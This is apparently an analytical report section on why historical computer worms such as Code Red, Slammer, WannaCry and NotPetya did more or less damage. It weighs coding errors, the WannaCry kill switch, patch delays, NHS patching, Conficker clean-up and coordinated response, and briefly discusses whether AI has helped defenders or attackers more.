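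WannaCry had a similar problem with Windows XP, a system from 2001 that many organisations still used in 2017. Kryptos Logic, an American security company, tested the worm and found that it tended to crash XP machines instead of infecting them, although early reports had blamed XP for the damage to British hospitals. Kaspersky's figures supported this finding, with about 98% of the infected machines running Windows 7. Owners of crashed machines had to restart them, perhaps several times, but the files survived.

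Nobody has measured how many infections this prevented. XP ran on well under a tenth of desktop computers by then. Most of these were probably vulnerable, because Microsoft had ended public support for XP in 2014 and released the patch for it only after the outbreak began. XP therefore made up a larger share of vulnerable computers than of all computers.

### Payloads that missed

Code Red was meant to flood the White House website, but its author wrote the site's numeric address into the code instead of its name. The worm also checked that a website was answering at that address before flooding it. Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that these features made the attack "trivially easy" to disable, and the White House disabled it by moving its site to another address.

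According to *The Code Red Worm*, each infected computer was set to send 400 megabytes in four and a half hours. If all 359,000 had done so, the flood would have reached about 70 gigabits a second, roughly 40% of the peak traffic from Slammer's scans. The true figure would have been lower because many of the machines were on slow home connections. But the traffic would have converged on one place, and the networks along the way would have had to carry it.

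Blaster's copies were supposed to flood Microsoft's update service, but the code targeted an address that Microsoft hardly used. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Cleanup* (2003) noted that Windows fetched its updates from a different address. According to Help Net Security's *Worm Attack Succeeds and Fails at the Same Time*, the antivirus company F-Secure thought the worm's author had probably meant to use that address and made a slight mistake.

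The mistake alone did not stop the flood, because the old address had redirected visitors to the real service. But it let Microsoft give up the old address with little disruption. If the worm had aimed at the address built into Windows, withdrawing it would have cut off everyone who needed the patch. By then Blaster had reached more than 423,000 systems, according to a Symantec count reported in IT World Canada's *Blaster worm attack a bust*.

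eWeek's *Blasters Near Miss and an Apology From Microsoft* argued that the address was one of several poorly written details that slowed the worm or reduced its impact. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005), in *The Blaster Worm*, also found an error in how the code for the flood handled random numbers and concluded that the author did not understand them well. Even so, Blaster infected at least 100,000 machines by their estimate, and it was still spreading two years later.

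WannaCry's payment bug is a more doubtful example of an error that reduced harm. The program was supposed to give each victim a separate Bitcoin address so that the attackers could tell who had paid, but it normally showed everyone one of the same three addresses. Symantec reported this within days, and the news that paying might not bring files back probably discouraged some victims from paying.

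This reduced the attackers' income but not the victims' losses, which were mostly lost work and files. Some people who paid may have been worse off, since the attackers could not easily match a payment to a machine. Other errors in the program did help victims. Kaspersky analysts found that it sometimes left original files on the disk in a form that ordinary recovery software could restore, though they did not measure how many people got their files back this way.

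### The error that caused an outage

Of the nine worms, only the Morris worm caused most of its damage through a mistake in its code. A new copy normally quit if the machine already had the worm, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to this check to protect their machines, so he made the new copy keep running anyway one time in seven.

The effect depends on how often the worm tries to infect a machine. A machine that receives seven attempts in a week gets about one extra copy, which its owner may never notice, but a machine that receives 70 in an evening gets about ten. Each extra copy also looks for other machines to infect, which increases the number of attempts everywhere.

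The check also failed in ways Morris had not planned. *Me code write good*, Canavan's 2006 talk on errors in malicious programs, points out that several copies could arrive on a clean machine at once, and that the exchange between copies could time out on a slow or busy machine. The check was therefore least reliable on machines that were already overloaded, which made the overload worse.

Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, estimates that the worm infected at least one in 20 internet computers, and says that administrators at infected sites spent at least a day fighting it. We Live Security, the blog of the antivirus company ESET, gives the more familiar figure of about 6,000 machines out of 60,000, or one in ten. If copies of the worm had not piled up on infected machines, most owners might have lost only a little computing time.

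However, the overload also shortened the outbreak. Administrators quickly noticed that their machines had slowed down, and experts had solutions within hours. Without the overload, the worm might have spread unnoticed for much longer. It would probably still have done less damage overall, because it had no payload, but if it had carried a destructive one, the early warning would have been very valuable.

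### How common such errors are

The outbreaks in this comparison are a poor guide to how often errors stop a worm, because a worm that fails completely never becomes famous. John Canavan, who worked at Symantec, wrote in the summary of his talk that for every infection by the Spybot family that had built a network of 100,000 hijacked machines, there were 20 variants that could not connect to their controller. For every successful email worm like Netsky, he added, there was one that crashed before sending any copies.

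Even if these illustrations were actual counts, errors would not be a dependable limit. If one variant in 21 works, and each variant's chance is independent of the others, then 21 variants give a 64% chance that at least one works, and 60 give a 95% chance. A failed variant does almost no damage, so most of the damage comes from the few that work, however many fail.

Worms can also spread despite errors in their code. Canavan found an error in the first line of code of Sobig, the email worm of 2003, and many small ones that suggested its author had not tested it properly. Sobig still spread widely, and its sixth variant became one of the biggest threats of that year. Code Red's fixed seed, in contrast, crippled its spread. Canavan concluded that an error can decide whether a threat is critical, but he advised analysts who have only observed a program from outside to assume that it may work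 as intended on other systems.

His example of Blackmal, an email worm of January 2006, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an error limited a worm's damage. The worm may have infected up to 1.8 million machines and was programmed to overwrite documents on the third of each month. The expected widespread damage never came. An error spared some machines, depending on what drives they had, but heavy press coverage had also warned owners.

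### How long errors protect anyone

Code Red's fixed seed limited the worm's spread for seven days. Maiffret described the error publicly on 17 July, two days before the version without it appeared. *The Code Red Worm* mentions that some people blamed eEye's publication for the improved version, but there is no public evidence either way. The original author may have noticed the error from the slow spread, and nobody has established whether the same person released both versions.

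According to Symantec, WannaCry's attackers corrected the error in its payment code soon after the release, but most victims already had the faulty version. Correcting Witty would have made little difference, because few vulnerable machines were left to infect by the time anyone could have done it. Errors last longest when a worm's author has lost interest or is afraid of being caught.

We Live Security argued in 2013 that worms will always contain errors, because nobody can test a worm against every combination of machines and networks it will meet after its release. This seems right, but the errors won't necessarily be large enough to matter. Slammer reached nearly every vulnerable machine despite its errors. Canavan said in 2006 that most worm authors had until recently been amateurs who tested very little, but that professionals were now writing more effective code for particular targets.

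The fixed seed held Code Red to about 3% of the machines that the later version infected. Nobody had to do anything to get this protection, but it disappeared everywhere at once when the version without the error appeared. Patching prevented a smaller share of infections, but its protection lasted longer. When Code Red returned on 1 August to a partly patched population, Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses in the first day, nearly a quarter fewer than in July.

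## Chance discoveries and accidents of timing

Code Red's fixed seed was lucky for everyone with a vulnerable server because it slowed the whole outbreak. The clearest case of this kind of luck is the WannaCry kill switch. Other lucky breaks have helped only one victim while the worm kept spreading elsewhere, and the best-known of these is Maersk's recovery from NotPetya. The two kinds are easy to confuse because the most memorable stories are often about a single victim.

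### How the kill switch worked, and who found it

A kill switch is a condition in a worm's code that makes it stop. When WannaCry reached a new machine, it first tried to contact a web address made of a long string of random-looking letters, and it was written to quit if the attempt succeeded. Nobody had registered that address, so the attempt failed, and the worm encrypted the machine's files and looked for other machines to infect.

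WannaCry began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017, at 07:44 UTC according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic, had taken that week off. Writing as MalwareTech (2017) in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, he recalled returning from lunch at about half past two to find reports of attacks on hospitals all over Britain. He got a copy of the program from a fellow researcher, ran it on a test machine and saw it look up the unregistered address. He registered the address straight away, for $10.69 according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*.

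Hutchins did not know what the address was for. He pointed it at a sinkhole, a server that defenders use to count the infected machines that contact it, expecting to learn where the worm was spreading. An analyst at another company then asked him for a copy of the worm and could not get it to do anything. At about half past six, a colleague who had looked at the code told Hutchins that registering the address had triggered the encryption of everyone's files. Another researcher had just announced the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice more. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

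The exact time the outbreak stopped is uncertain. Salim Neino, the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, told the US Congress that his team had found the check at about 10:00 Eastern time, or 14:00 UTC (Neino 2017, *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*). Wikipedia gives 15:03 UTC for the end of the attack. Some of the difference may be the time a new address takes to work across the internet. Either way, the worm had spread freely for between six and seven and a half hours, and the switch did nothing for machines whose files the worm had already encrypted.

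### How many machines contacted it

Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, published its counts two weeks later in *WannaCry* (2017). About 100,000 internet addresses contacted the sinkhole in the first two days and about 727,000 in the first two weeks. Most of these contacts came from machines that the worm had broken into and then left unharmed. The company thought the number of addresses understated the number of machines. Some addresses made tens of thousands of requests a day, which suggests many infected machines were sharing them.

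Neino reported 60 million blocked attempts in the first month, and a second Kryptos Logic post, *WannaCry* (2017), put the total at about 900 million by December. These totals are a poor measure of how many machines were attacked, because the worm could attack the same one repeatedly. One hospital on the American east coast accounted for about 275,000 attempts in two days in June, and Neino thought its managers had probably not noticed.

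The number of machines the worm damaged in the first hours, before the switch worked, is just as uncertain, with estimates differing by a factor of up to ten. The company's first post estimated a few hundred thousand. About three weeks later, Neino told Congress that the worm might have affected one to two million, compared with the widely reported 200,000.

The kill switch worked only while the worm could reach the sinkhole server. Attackers flooded that server with traffic, some of it from Mirai, a large network of hijacked devices. If they had knocked it offline, the outbreak could have resumed. Kryptos Logic kept it running, later with free help from Amazon and Cloudflare. The company also suspected that some internet providers and firewall operators had blocked the server's address for a time, which would have exposed the machines they were trying to protect.

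### Versions without the check

Hutchins warned the day after the outbreak began that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Altered copies appeared within about a day, but the first ones researchers noticed differed only in the address they checked. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported on 15 May that the firm had registered one of these addresses, which was receiving about one contact a second. Kryptos Logic thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original program.

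Versions with no working kill-switch check probably also appeared within two days, although the evidence for the date is weak. It comes from *WannaCry Aftershock*, an article by the security vendor Xcitium, which dates them to between 12 and 14 May. These versions lasted for years. In 2019 the British security company Sophos counted more than 12,000 variants in its *WannaCry Aftershock* and regarded their ability to get round the kill switch as the most important change. However, their payload was apparently damaged. Sophos came across the original program, which could still encrypt files, only 40 times, few enough that the sightings could have come from researchers running tests.

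The kill switch was therefore about as easy to remove as Code Red's fixed seed, but removing it did much less harm. No version that had a working payload and lacked the kill-switch check seems to have spread widely. Patching must be part of the reason. Another part is that the attackers seem to have given up, and whoever altered the program afterwards either could not or did not want to make it destructive again. Kryptos Logic remarked that anyone seeking money or damage could easily have released a version without the check.

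### Why the check was there

One theory is that WannaCry's creators added the address check so they could stop the worm if it got out of hand. Hutchins thought it was a badly planned attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers run suspicious programs on isolated test systems, some of which answer every web request, even for addresses that don't exist. A program can therefore request a nonexistent address and quit if it gets an answer, because it is probably being studied. The malware Necurs used a similar test. When Hutchins registered WannaCry's address, every new copy got an answer and quit, as it would have on a test system.

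Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither theory satisfactory. He had worked with sinkholes, and he argued that people in the field knew somebody would register such an address very quickly. He also dismissed a rumour that Hutchins had planted the check to make himself a hero. The rumour spread after the FBI arrested Hutchins in August 2017 over an unrelated program.

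Grooten's objection is only strong if the worm's authors were competent, and the faulty payment code suggests they were careless. The check seems most likely to have been a failed attempt to avoid analysis, but nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows. If the group intended it as a safety device, their caution deserves some of the credit for stopping the outbreak. If they were trying to avoid analysis, the check was a coding error that happened to help the defenders.

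### What would have followed without it

According to the growth equation, the kill switch prevented many infections if WannaCry was still early in its growth on the afternoon of 12 May, but few if it had already infected most of the machines it could reach. The 727,000 IP addresses that contacted the sinkhole over the next two weeks suggest that many vulnerable machines were left, although some belonged to machines infected earlier, which contacted it again whenever they restarted.

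| Source | What it assumes | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Kryptos Logic, May 2017 | No kill switch | Tens of millions of machines infected, or more |
| Kryptos Logic, December 2017 | No kill switch | Tens of billions of dollars in losses worldwide |
| RMS, November 2017 | No patch, and a slower discovery of the switch | Billions of dollars in insurable losses in the US |
| CyberCube, 2024 | A later patch and no kill switch | $4.5 billion to $7.4 billion in insured losses in the US |

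Kryptos Logic's estimates are the highest, and the company had an interest in them because its researcher had found the kill switch. The estimates from RMS and CyberCube are lower, but these firms also have an interest in them because they sell catastrophe models to insurers. RMS's *Reimagining the WannaCry Cyberattack* (2017) is a short article announcing a webinar and doesn't show its calculations.

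CyberCube's *Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis* models changes to the outbreak one at a time, keeping each earlier change. With a later patch, about 3,300 companies are attacked and about 940 make insurance claims. Removing the kill switch as well raises the number of companies attacked to about 4,500 and nearly doubles the number of claims, to about 1,800. This estimate doesn't apply directly to the real outbreak, when the patch had been available for two months and fewer machines were vulnerable. It also covers only American companies with separate cyber insurance, at 2024 levels of coverage, so it excludes the British hospitals.

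CyberCube's later steps make a bigger difference. Removing any immediate fix raises the number of companies to nearly 7,500, and giving the worm better code then raises it to about 33,800. If the model is roughly right, the kill switch prevented a serious loss, but WannaCry's poor code prevented a much larger one.

### Was the luck earned?

Some people dispute that the kill switch was found by luck. Hutchins had registered several thousand suspicious addresses in the previous year as part of his job, and he routinely looked for ways to use them to stop the malware. His employer insisted that the discovery was no accident. Grooten thought that somebody was bound to register the kill switch's address and that Hutchins was just the first.

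Grooten is probably right about the discovery, since a different company, Check Point, registered the next address within days. If Hutchins had stayed longer at lunch, another researcher would probably have stopped the outbreak that evening or over the weekend. Hutchins may have stopped it some hours earlier than someone else would have, which matters a lot when a worm is growing quickly.

The effect of the registration was still luck. Hutchins expected to count infected machines, and his colleague's mistake about the encryption shows that the team did not know what registering the address would do. Watching for unregistered addresses also helps only against programs that contact one. Slammer and Witty did not, so it would not have helped against them, and both spread too fast for a researcher to act.

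### Maersk's surviving server

Luck helped one company, Maersk, recover from NotPetya. The worm destroyed all but one of Maersk's copies of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records a company's users and computers and controls who may log on to what. Maersk could not have restored the rest of its network without a copy, and the last one survived because a power cut had taken its server offline before the worm arrived.

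The familiar version of the story puts this server in Ghana, but Lagos, Nigeria, is better supported. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* traces the Ghana version to a journalist's reconstruction, not an official report. Two of Maersk's security chiefs have said the server was in Lagos. Adam Banks, who ran the recovery, said so in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), and Andrew Powell, who joined the company a year after the attack, said so in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*.

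According to Banks, the local administrator removed the server's disk, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect him and the disk. Banks estimated that this shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks. Even with the disk, restoring Active Directory took nine days, which Powell considered far too slow.

The server did not save the machines that NotPetya had already infected. Banks told Computer Weekly that the worm had hit 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. In the Copenhagen office, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked. Maersk brought in 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, and Banks said it took three months to get the business fully back online. He put the cost at $700 million excluding lost revenue, more than twice the highest figure the company gave at the time.

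Chance also helped the worm. Banks said an administrator with wide access had logged on to the server running the Ukrainian tax software the day before the attack, and NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials and used them to spread. Maersk had planned to move the server to the cloud the following weekend.

Even if another month of disruption had doubled Maersk's losses, the extra $700 million would have added only 7% to the estimated $10 billion in damage from NotPetya. The extra $700 million excludes the losses of Maersk's customers, which could have exceeded Maersk's own in a longer shutdown. Powell said Maersk carried about a fifth of the world's shipments and that one European clothing retailer nearly ran out of stock. But the surviving server did not help the hundreds of other companies NotPetya had damaged, and Powell believed two American ones had suffered more than Maersk.

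### The day and hour of release

Slammer began to spread at about 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, which was half past midnight in New York, Friday evening in California and early afternoon in East Asia. The hour probably had little effect on how many machines were infected, because the database servers that Slammer attacked usually run all night. The timing should have reduced the disruption from the congestion, since most American and European offices were closed. But fewer engineers were at work to deal with it, and cash machines, airlines and emergency lines are busy at weekends too.

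Slammer would probably have cost more if it had been released on a Monday morning, because more working time would have been lost. How much more is a guess, because the RMS and CyberCube studies cover WannaCry, not Slammer. The timing may not have been luck, since Slammer's author could have chosen the hour. Witty also began on a Friday evening in the United States.

WannaCry's timing was worse for Europe than for America. It began at 08:44 in London, as hospitals and offices were starting work, when it was 03:44 in New York. By the time the kill switch took effect, it was between ten and eleven in the morning in New York and earlier in California, so many American offices had been open for only an hour or two, or not at all. The weekend then gave owners two days to install the patch before most staff returned.

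The date of WannaCry's release mattered more than the time of day. The worm appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, but the hackers who leaked the flaw had tried to auction their stolen tools in January, before any patch existed. RMS suggested that a worm released then might have infected ten times as many Windows 7 computers.

### How many outbreaks had a lucky break

Of the nine outbreaks, only WannaCry clearly had a chance discovery that limited the total damage. Slammer's Saturday release is a possible second case, but it would have reduced the cost, not the number of infections. Code Red would be another if errors by the author counted as luck. NotPetya's famous piece of luck helped only one company. Morris, Blaster, Witty, Conficker and Stuxnet have no well-known equivalent. On the night of the Morris worm, Robert Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous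 message explaining how to stop it, but the appeals court noted that the message arrived too late because the network was clogged.

Chance, like coding errors, probably stops worms early more often than famous outbreaks suggest. WannaCry had spread for more than six hours and disrupted hospitals across Britain before Hutchins registered the address.

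## Patches released in time and installed late

In seven of the nine outbreaks, the maker of the flawed program had announced a fix before the worm appeared, so owners could have avoided infection by installing it. The patch gap is the time between the fix and the worm.

| Outbreak | Fix announced | Worm first seen | Patch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 24 days (31 for the fast-spreading version) |
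| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 day |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 days |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days |

Microsoft almost certainly released the Code Red fix on 18 June, the date on its bulletin (Microsoft, 2001). In *IIS Security Tip* (2001), a mailing-list thread, a website owner passes on the company's email from that afternoon and adds that he has just installed the fix. Moore and colleagues date the fix to 26 June, which would shorten the gap to 16 days.

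The gap between patch and outbreak means less for NotPetya than for the other worms. NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also spread with stolen passwords, so it could infect machines that had the patch.

The Morris worm and Stuxnet are not in the table because their victims had no fix to install. During the night of the Morris outbreak, Keith Bostic and others at Berkeley wrote the first fixes for the flaws the worm used. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and the company released the last of the four patches in December 2010, six months after the worm was discovered.

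### Why a patch protects other people's machines

A patch protects the machine that has it and also slows the worm's spread to other machines, because K falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines.

The second effect, slower spread, can be much larger than it sounds. With Code Red's K of 1.8 an hour and 359,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that starts on one machine infects about 180,000 in seven hours. If owners had already patched half of the machines, K would be 0.9 and the worm would infect about 600 in the same time.

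Given enough time, Code Red would still have reached all of the unpatched machines, but it stopped spreading at midnight, about 14 hours after it began. The equation gives about 112,000 infections by then, so patching half of the machines would have prevented more than two thirds of the actual infections.

Having fewer vulnerable machines slows a worm, but the extra time helps only if defenders can act in it. Without congestion, Slammer would have infected 90% of its targets in just under two minutes. With half as many targets, it would have taken less than four minutes, which is still too little time for anyone to react.

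### How quickly owners installed the fix

Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the 359,000 addresses that Code Red had infected on 19 July and checked whether the machine there still had the flaw. Until the end of July, the share with the patch rose by an average of 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share rose quickly, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm returned.

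Patching rates differed widely between countries. By 14 August, 66% of the British machines that answered had the patch, compared with 60% in the United States, 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. The researchers concluded that warnings were not getting through to countries where people don't speak English. Language can't be the whole explanation, since Germany, at 56%, did much better than Australia, at 37%. American universities did best, at 81%.

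Staniford and colleagues inferred from the fall in K between July and 1 August that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines, but the survey found the patch on only 32%. Both may be right, because between a quarter and nearly all of the survey's attempts to connect failed in the ten domains with the most victims. Some of those machines had probably just changed address, but the owners of others may have switched off the web server or blocked access to it, which also kept the worm out.

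The number of infections on 1 August fits the survey better. If 32% of the 359,000 machines were safe, about 244,000 could still be infected, and the worm infected about 275,000 addresses that day.

This survey covered only machines whose owners had left the flaw open for a month, so it cannot show how many owners had patched in time. Eric Rescorla, an independent security consultant, began measuring before there was a worm. In *Security holes... Who cares?* (2003), he followed 891 web servers that used OpenSSL, a free program for encrypting web traffic. OpenSSL's developers announced a serious flaw on 30 July 2002 and released patches within minutes. The Slapper worm, which used the flaw, appeared 45 days later.

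| Time since the announcement | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 84% |
| 1 week | 77% |
| 2 weeks | More than two thirds |
| 27 days | 60% |
| 45 days, when Slapper appeared | Almost 60% |
| Projected level after Slapper | 32% |

Nearly everyone who acted on the announcement did so within three weeks. The Slapper worm set off a second round of patching, which also slowed down. In November, about two months after the worm appeared, three in ten of the servers were still vulnerable (Lemos 2002, *Security holes aren't being filled*).

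Rescorla concluded that administrators fall into three groups of roughly equal size. One patches when it hears of a flaw, another waits until somebody is attacking, and the third does nothing.

Patching also depended on who ran the server and how old its software was. After 27 days, 71% of servers in networks with four or fewer servers in the sample were still vulnerable, compared with only 15% of the 69 servers at one large hosting company, where a single decision protected dozens of websites. Of the servers that had been running the newest version of OpenSSL before the announcement, 70% got a fix, but fewer than 10% of those running much older versions did.

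If other owners behave like these, the time between a patch and a worm matters mainly in the first three weeks. A worm that arrives 24 days after the patch, like Code Red, would find almost as many unpatched machines as one that arrives after 185 days, like Slammer.

Rescorla studied one flaw in a small sample of servers and warned against drawing firm conclusions from the results. The study also dates from before most computers installed updates automatically. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that by January 2009, two to three months after Microsoft released the patch for Conficker's flaw, about a third of Windows machines still did not have it. Windows machines were patched considerably faster than the OpenSSL servers, most likely because of automatic updates, but enough remained unpatched for a worm to infect millions.

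### Why they waited

Some of the delay was reasonable. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes a trade-off between patching too early, when the patch may still contain errors, and patching too late, when an attacker may already have broken in. Many of the administrators who ignored the OpenSSL announcement but reacted to Slapper may have been weighing these risks.

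The patch for Slammer's flaw was especially hard to install. According to *Slammer* (Panko, 2003), Microsoft did not cause the delay, since it released the patch a week after a researcher reported the flaw. But administrators had to make many of the changes by hand, after first installing an earlier package of updates. Another patch, released in October, could undo the first one unless the administrator chose a particular option. An easier version came out on 17 January 2003, eight days before the worm, and many firms were probably still testing it when the worm appeared.

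Other owners did not know they had the flawed program, because a smaller edition of Microsoft's database came hidden inside other software. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, had patched all its servers in July 2002, but desktop computers with the smaller edition still clogged its network. A manager at the security company TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on its network were vulnerable. Slammer also hit Microsoft.

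Panko still thought it unacceptable for so many administrators to leave important databases unprotected for six months. Some had installed the patch easily enough, and one wrote that all of his organisation's servers had it within 72 hours of its release.

### The NHS and WannaCry

NHS Digital, the IT organisation of England's National Health Service (NHS), twice told hospitals to install the Windows patch before the outbreak, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for the British parliament. The first alert came on 17 March, three days after Microsoft released the patch, and the second on 28 April, two weeks before the outbreak.

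WannaCry nevertheless locked computers at 595 family doctors' practices and at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments.

The auditors found that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. Replacing every Windows XP machine, which early reports had blamed, would therefore have prevented only a minority of the infections. Windows XP ran on only about 5% of NHS equipment and Windows 7 on more than 90%, so the finding doesn't show that Windows 7 devices were at higher risk than the rest.

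The Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and failed all of them, but it could not order them to fix anything. Two regulators, NHS Improvement and the Care Quality Commission, could order trusts to improve, but neither dealt mainly with computer security. Hospitals also had to rely on manufacturers to update some scanners, which had XP built in.

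Bad management in general does not seem to explain which trusts were infected. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership. Size mattered more, as 23 of the 34 infected trusts had more staff than the median trust. This makes sense because a large organisation has more machines to overlook, and one overlooked machine may be enough to let in a worm that spreads through internal networks.

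Family doctors' practices moved much faster once the danger was obvious. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after the outbreak began, 3,486 of them, or 44%, had installed the necessary patches. Rescorla saw the same pattern after Slapper, but over several weeks instead of a weekend.

### The peak and the tail

Patching before a worm appears lowers the peak of the outbreak. Later patching mostly affects how long the outbreak lasts, though it can also lower the peak if the worm spreads slowly. Conficker grew for months, so each late patch still left it one fewer machine to infect. On 19 July 2001, Code Red spread so fast that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

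A patch does not necessarily remove a worm that has already infected a computer. Conficker, unlike Code Red, survived a restart. It also turned off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites, so its victims could not easily get the patch or a removal tool.

Asghari and colleagues studied how long the Conficker clean-up took, using records of the infected machines that contacted defenders' sinkholes between February 2009 and September 2014. Conficker is unusually well suited to such a study because its operators lost control of most of the network early and then abandoned it, so the later numbers mainly reflect cleaning rather than new attacks. The researchers counted addresses hour by hour to avoid counting a machine again each time its address changed. They estimated the growth, peak and decline of the infection in each of 62 countries.

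In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, half of the machines are clean after about 18 months, and 6% are still infected after six years. Nearly a million machines worldwide still had the worm at the end of the study. DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet addresses, still saw more than 700,000 infected addresses almost seven years after the worm appeared.

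Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. Asghari and colleagues found that these programmes had no visible effect on Conficker. A country's level of technological development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries. Clean-up even seemed to be slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers.

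This is strong evidence about Conficker but weaker evidence about the programmes. Germany's programme started in 2010, and its staff told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier. Internet providers may also have seen little point in acting against a worm that nobody controlled any more.

The infections that remained after Conficker's peak cost relatively little because the worm was idle. If each infected machine had been losing data or money every day, most of the damage could have come after the peak. Even so, the machines were not harmless. The researchers found that Conficker infections overlapped with those of GameOver Zeus, a program criminals used to steal banking passwords.

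### Attackers need less time now

The gaps in the table are long by recent standards. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. It knew of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited. Attackers began exploiting 97 of them before there was a patch, and more than half of the other 41 within a month of the patch.

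VulnCheck, a company that keeps a list of exploited flaws, reports that roughly 30% of the flaws it added in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were publicly disclosed, up from about 24% in 2024. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet.

These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small minority of all flaws, and most of the attacks were break-ins at chosen targets, not worms. But they show that the gap can now be under three weeks, the range in which its length matters most. In Rescorla's sample, 84% of servers were vulnerable one day after the announcement and 60% after 27 days. A worm that arrived after one day would have had 1.4 times as many targets as one that arrived after 27 days, and spread 1.4 times as fast.

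### Has AI helped fixers or attackers more?

AI can already find and fix flaws without much human help. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for such systems. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to produce a fix. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

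Published results like these make it look as if AI has helped fixers more, but attackers have no reason to publish the flaws they find with AI. The number of those flaws is unknown, so a comparison of public counts is biased towards fixers, and it is still unclear which side AI has helped more.

Finding more flaws may not help defenders much by itself, because installing patches has usually taken longer than writing them. Microsoft fixed the flaw that Slammer used within a week, and the OpenSSL developers had patches ready when they announced their flaw, but many owners took months to install the patches or never did. More discoveries mean more patches for the same administrators to test. Each patch also gives attackers a good idea of where the flaw was, as Rescorla pointed out for software whose code is public, and AI agents can already turn some newly disclosed flaws into working attacks.

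AI could change this by testing and installing patches as well as writing them. Defenders would gain most from faster bug finding where the software's maker can update every copy itself, as with web browsers and online services. They would gain least in places like the NHS, where hospitals could not update their own scanners and the organisation that sent out the alerts could not order hospitals to patch their computers.

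## Filtering and coordinated response

Once a worm is loose, a patch usually reaches most machines too late. Defenders can act faster by blocking the worm's traffic, disconnecting machines, or cutting the worm off from its target or its operators. These measures often worked, but they rarely reduced the number of machines infected, because they came after the spread had peaked or acted on something else.

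| Outbreak | Main response | When it took effect | What it held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Disconnecting sites and sharing fixes | Within a day or two, after most infections | Length of the outage |
| Code Red, 2001 | Local filters; moving the White House website | Filters during the spread; the move before the flood was due | Infections at some sites; the flood |
| Slammer, 2003 | Blocking the worm's traffic | From within an hour, after nearly all infections | Congestion |
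| Blaster, 2003 | Withdrawing the address it was meant to flood | About four days in, before the flood was due | The flood |
| Conficker, 2008 | Registering the web addresses it would contact | In earnest after about ten weeks, while it was still spreading | What its operators could do |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Deleting infected software and blocking uploads | While it was still spreading | The spread itself |

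### Morris and the founding of CERT

Administrators fighting the Morris worm had nobody to call for help. By early morning on 3 November 1988, infected machines were running at a small fraction of their usual speed and email had almost stopped, according to Orman. Later that day, people still did not know whether the worm did anything besides spread, or whether one person or a group was behind it. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected their uninfected machines but also cut the sites off from the mailing lists where programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere were sending out fixes.

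Some large sites escaped because they had already put one restricted machine between their own network and the internet, and the worm apparently could not run on it. The US Defense Department had the beginnings of a similar barrier because it had split off its own network, Milnet, leaving only a handful of points where traffic could cross. The original plan was to strictly limit that traffic, but in 1988 those points had no controls.

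Within weeks, DARPA paid for a permanent contact point, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of flaws and break-ins, passed them to software makers and published warnings, and many countries later set up similar teams. People now had someone to call, but CERT could not order anyone to act, as the slow patching before Code Red's return showed.

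### Moving the target

Analysts had a week to study Code Red before its fast-spreading version appeared. They found the address it would flood and the starting date, 20 July, in its code, and the White House moved its site to another address in time. Microsoft had less time with Blaster, which appeared on 11 August 2003 and was due to start its flood on 16 August, but it withdrew the targeted address about a day before.

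Neither step prevented any infections. Code Red had already infected nearly all of its 359,000 victims, and Blaster went on spreading. Both steps also depended on the attack having a fixed target and a delay that gave analysts time to read the code. Witty began overwriting disks as soon as it infected a machine, and it had no single target that defenders could move.

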